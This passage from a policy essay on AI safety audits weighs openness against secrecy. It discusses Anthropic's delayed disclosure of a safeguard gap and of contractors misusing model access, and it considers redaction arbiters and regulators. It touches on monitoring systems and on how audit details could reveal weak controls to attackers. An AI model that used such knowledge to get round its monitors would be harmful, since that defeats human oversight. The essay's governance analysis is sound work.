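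The published account gave the cause, length and scale of the gap and described the search, without providing an obvious way to recreate the gap. But for about four months after the repair, readers of Anthropic's February report saw a "very low" risk rating that Anthropic later raised. A short notice in April that the rating was under review would have warned them without revealing anything about the filters.

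In April, Anthropic also learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. It blocked this access the same day but, as with the other incident, didn't disclose it until August. Under Project Zero's timetable, the details of both incidents would have been public by the end of May.

Delaying disclosure also affects other companies that might have the same fault. Anthropic said it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for them. Until the fault is fixed, an auditor could ask the company to warn its competitors privately through an industry body.

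### Openness against operational security

If companies can keep bad results secret, audits can become a form of advertising. Suppose ten AI companies commission audits and four do badly. If those four say nothing, the public sees only six favourable reports. Every published report may be accurate, but readers will think the industry is safer than it is.

Secrecy also makes it harder to improve the audits. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgment. For example, two auditors might disagree about whether a monitoring system is good enough. The next auditor would learn very little from their conclusions alone, but if they publish their evidence, other researchers can work out which one was right and use the answer in later audits.

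The case for secrecy is that audit evidence can show attackers which controls are weak and competitors how a company trains its models. Anthropic therefore prefers to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Even sharing evidence privately has risks, and METR called this year's attacks on its own systems near misses.

Publication can also discourage candour inside a company. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew about a possible harm and didn't respond could help establish negligence in court. Managers might therefore put less in writing. But the same risk gives them a good reason to fix problems quickly once an auditor reports them.

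Companies that disclose their failures may suffer for it while quieter competitors escape attention. The contractor gap brought Anthropic critical headlines, although The Next Web acknowledged that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz called the August report a moderately positive update overall, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. If every company had to make the same disclosures, honest companies would be at less of a disadvantage.

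The security argument for withholding information is strongest for specific details, such as where a gap is or what triggers an alarm. It is much weaker for the auditor's conclusion, how long a since-repaired failure lasted, or a manager's decision to ignore a warning. The worked example suggests that an auditor can often withhold the specific details and still publish these findings. Commercial secrets are harder to handle because the evidence that best supports a conclusion may be what a competitor wants. In such cases, the public has to rely on people who have read the full report.

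### Do the remedies work?

A company that has to give a reason for each redaction will probably think harder before redacting. But readers can't check the reason without seeing the redacted text. In the worked example, the company could label the sentence about the manager "operational security", and most readers would believe it. The labels in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 were more credible because METR had checked them against the redacted passages.

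Brundage and colleagues propose that an outside arbiter settle disputes over redactions. The arbiter would need a short deadline, perhaps ten working days, because otherwise a company could delay an embarrassing finding for months just by disputing it.

A more serious weakness is that an arbiter normally sees only the redactions that somebody disputes. An auditor who wants to be hired again may not contest a doubtful one. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but in the four-company pilot it still had what it called a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. The arbiter could address this by also examining a random sample of undisputed redactions.

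A regulator with the full text can compare it with the public version and act if the company has misled readers. EU regulators already receive unredacted audits of online platforms. The regulator doesn't need the company's goodwill. Homewood and colleagues suggest that governments could vouch for the reliability of reviews that other readers see in less detail, but warn that companies may censor themselves if detailed results go to bodies close to a regulator. Holding the full text also makes the regulator another target for hackers, so it should probably read the most dangerous passages at the company's offices.

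A regulator that receives the full text may still fail to act on it. Bank examiners knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but moved too slowly, and the public couldn't see this until the bank had failed. An AI regulator could make its work easier to judge by publishing how many redactions it examined each year and how many it reversed. If it examined 50, reversing two would give readers some reason to trust the rest, while reversing 20 would show them that companies were hiding too much.
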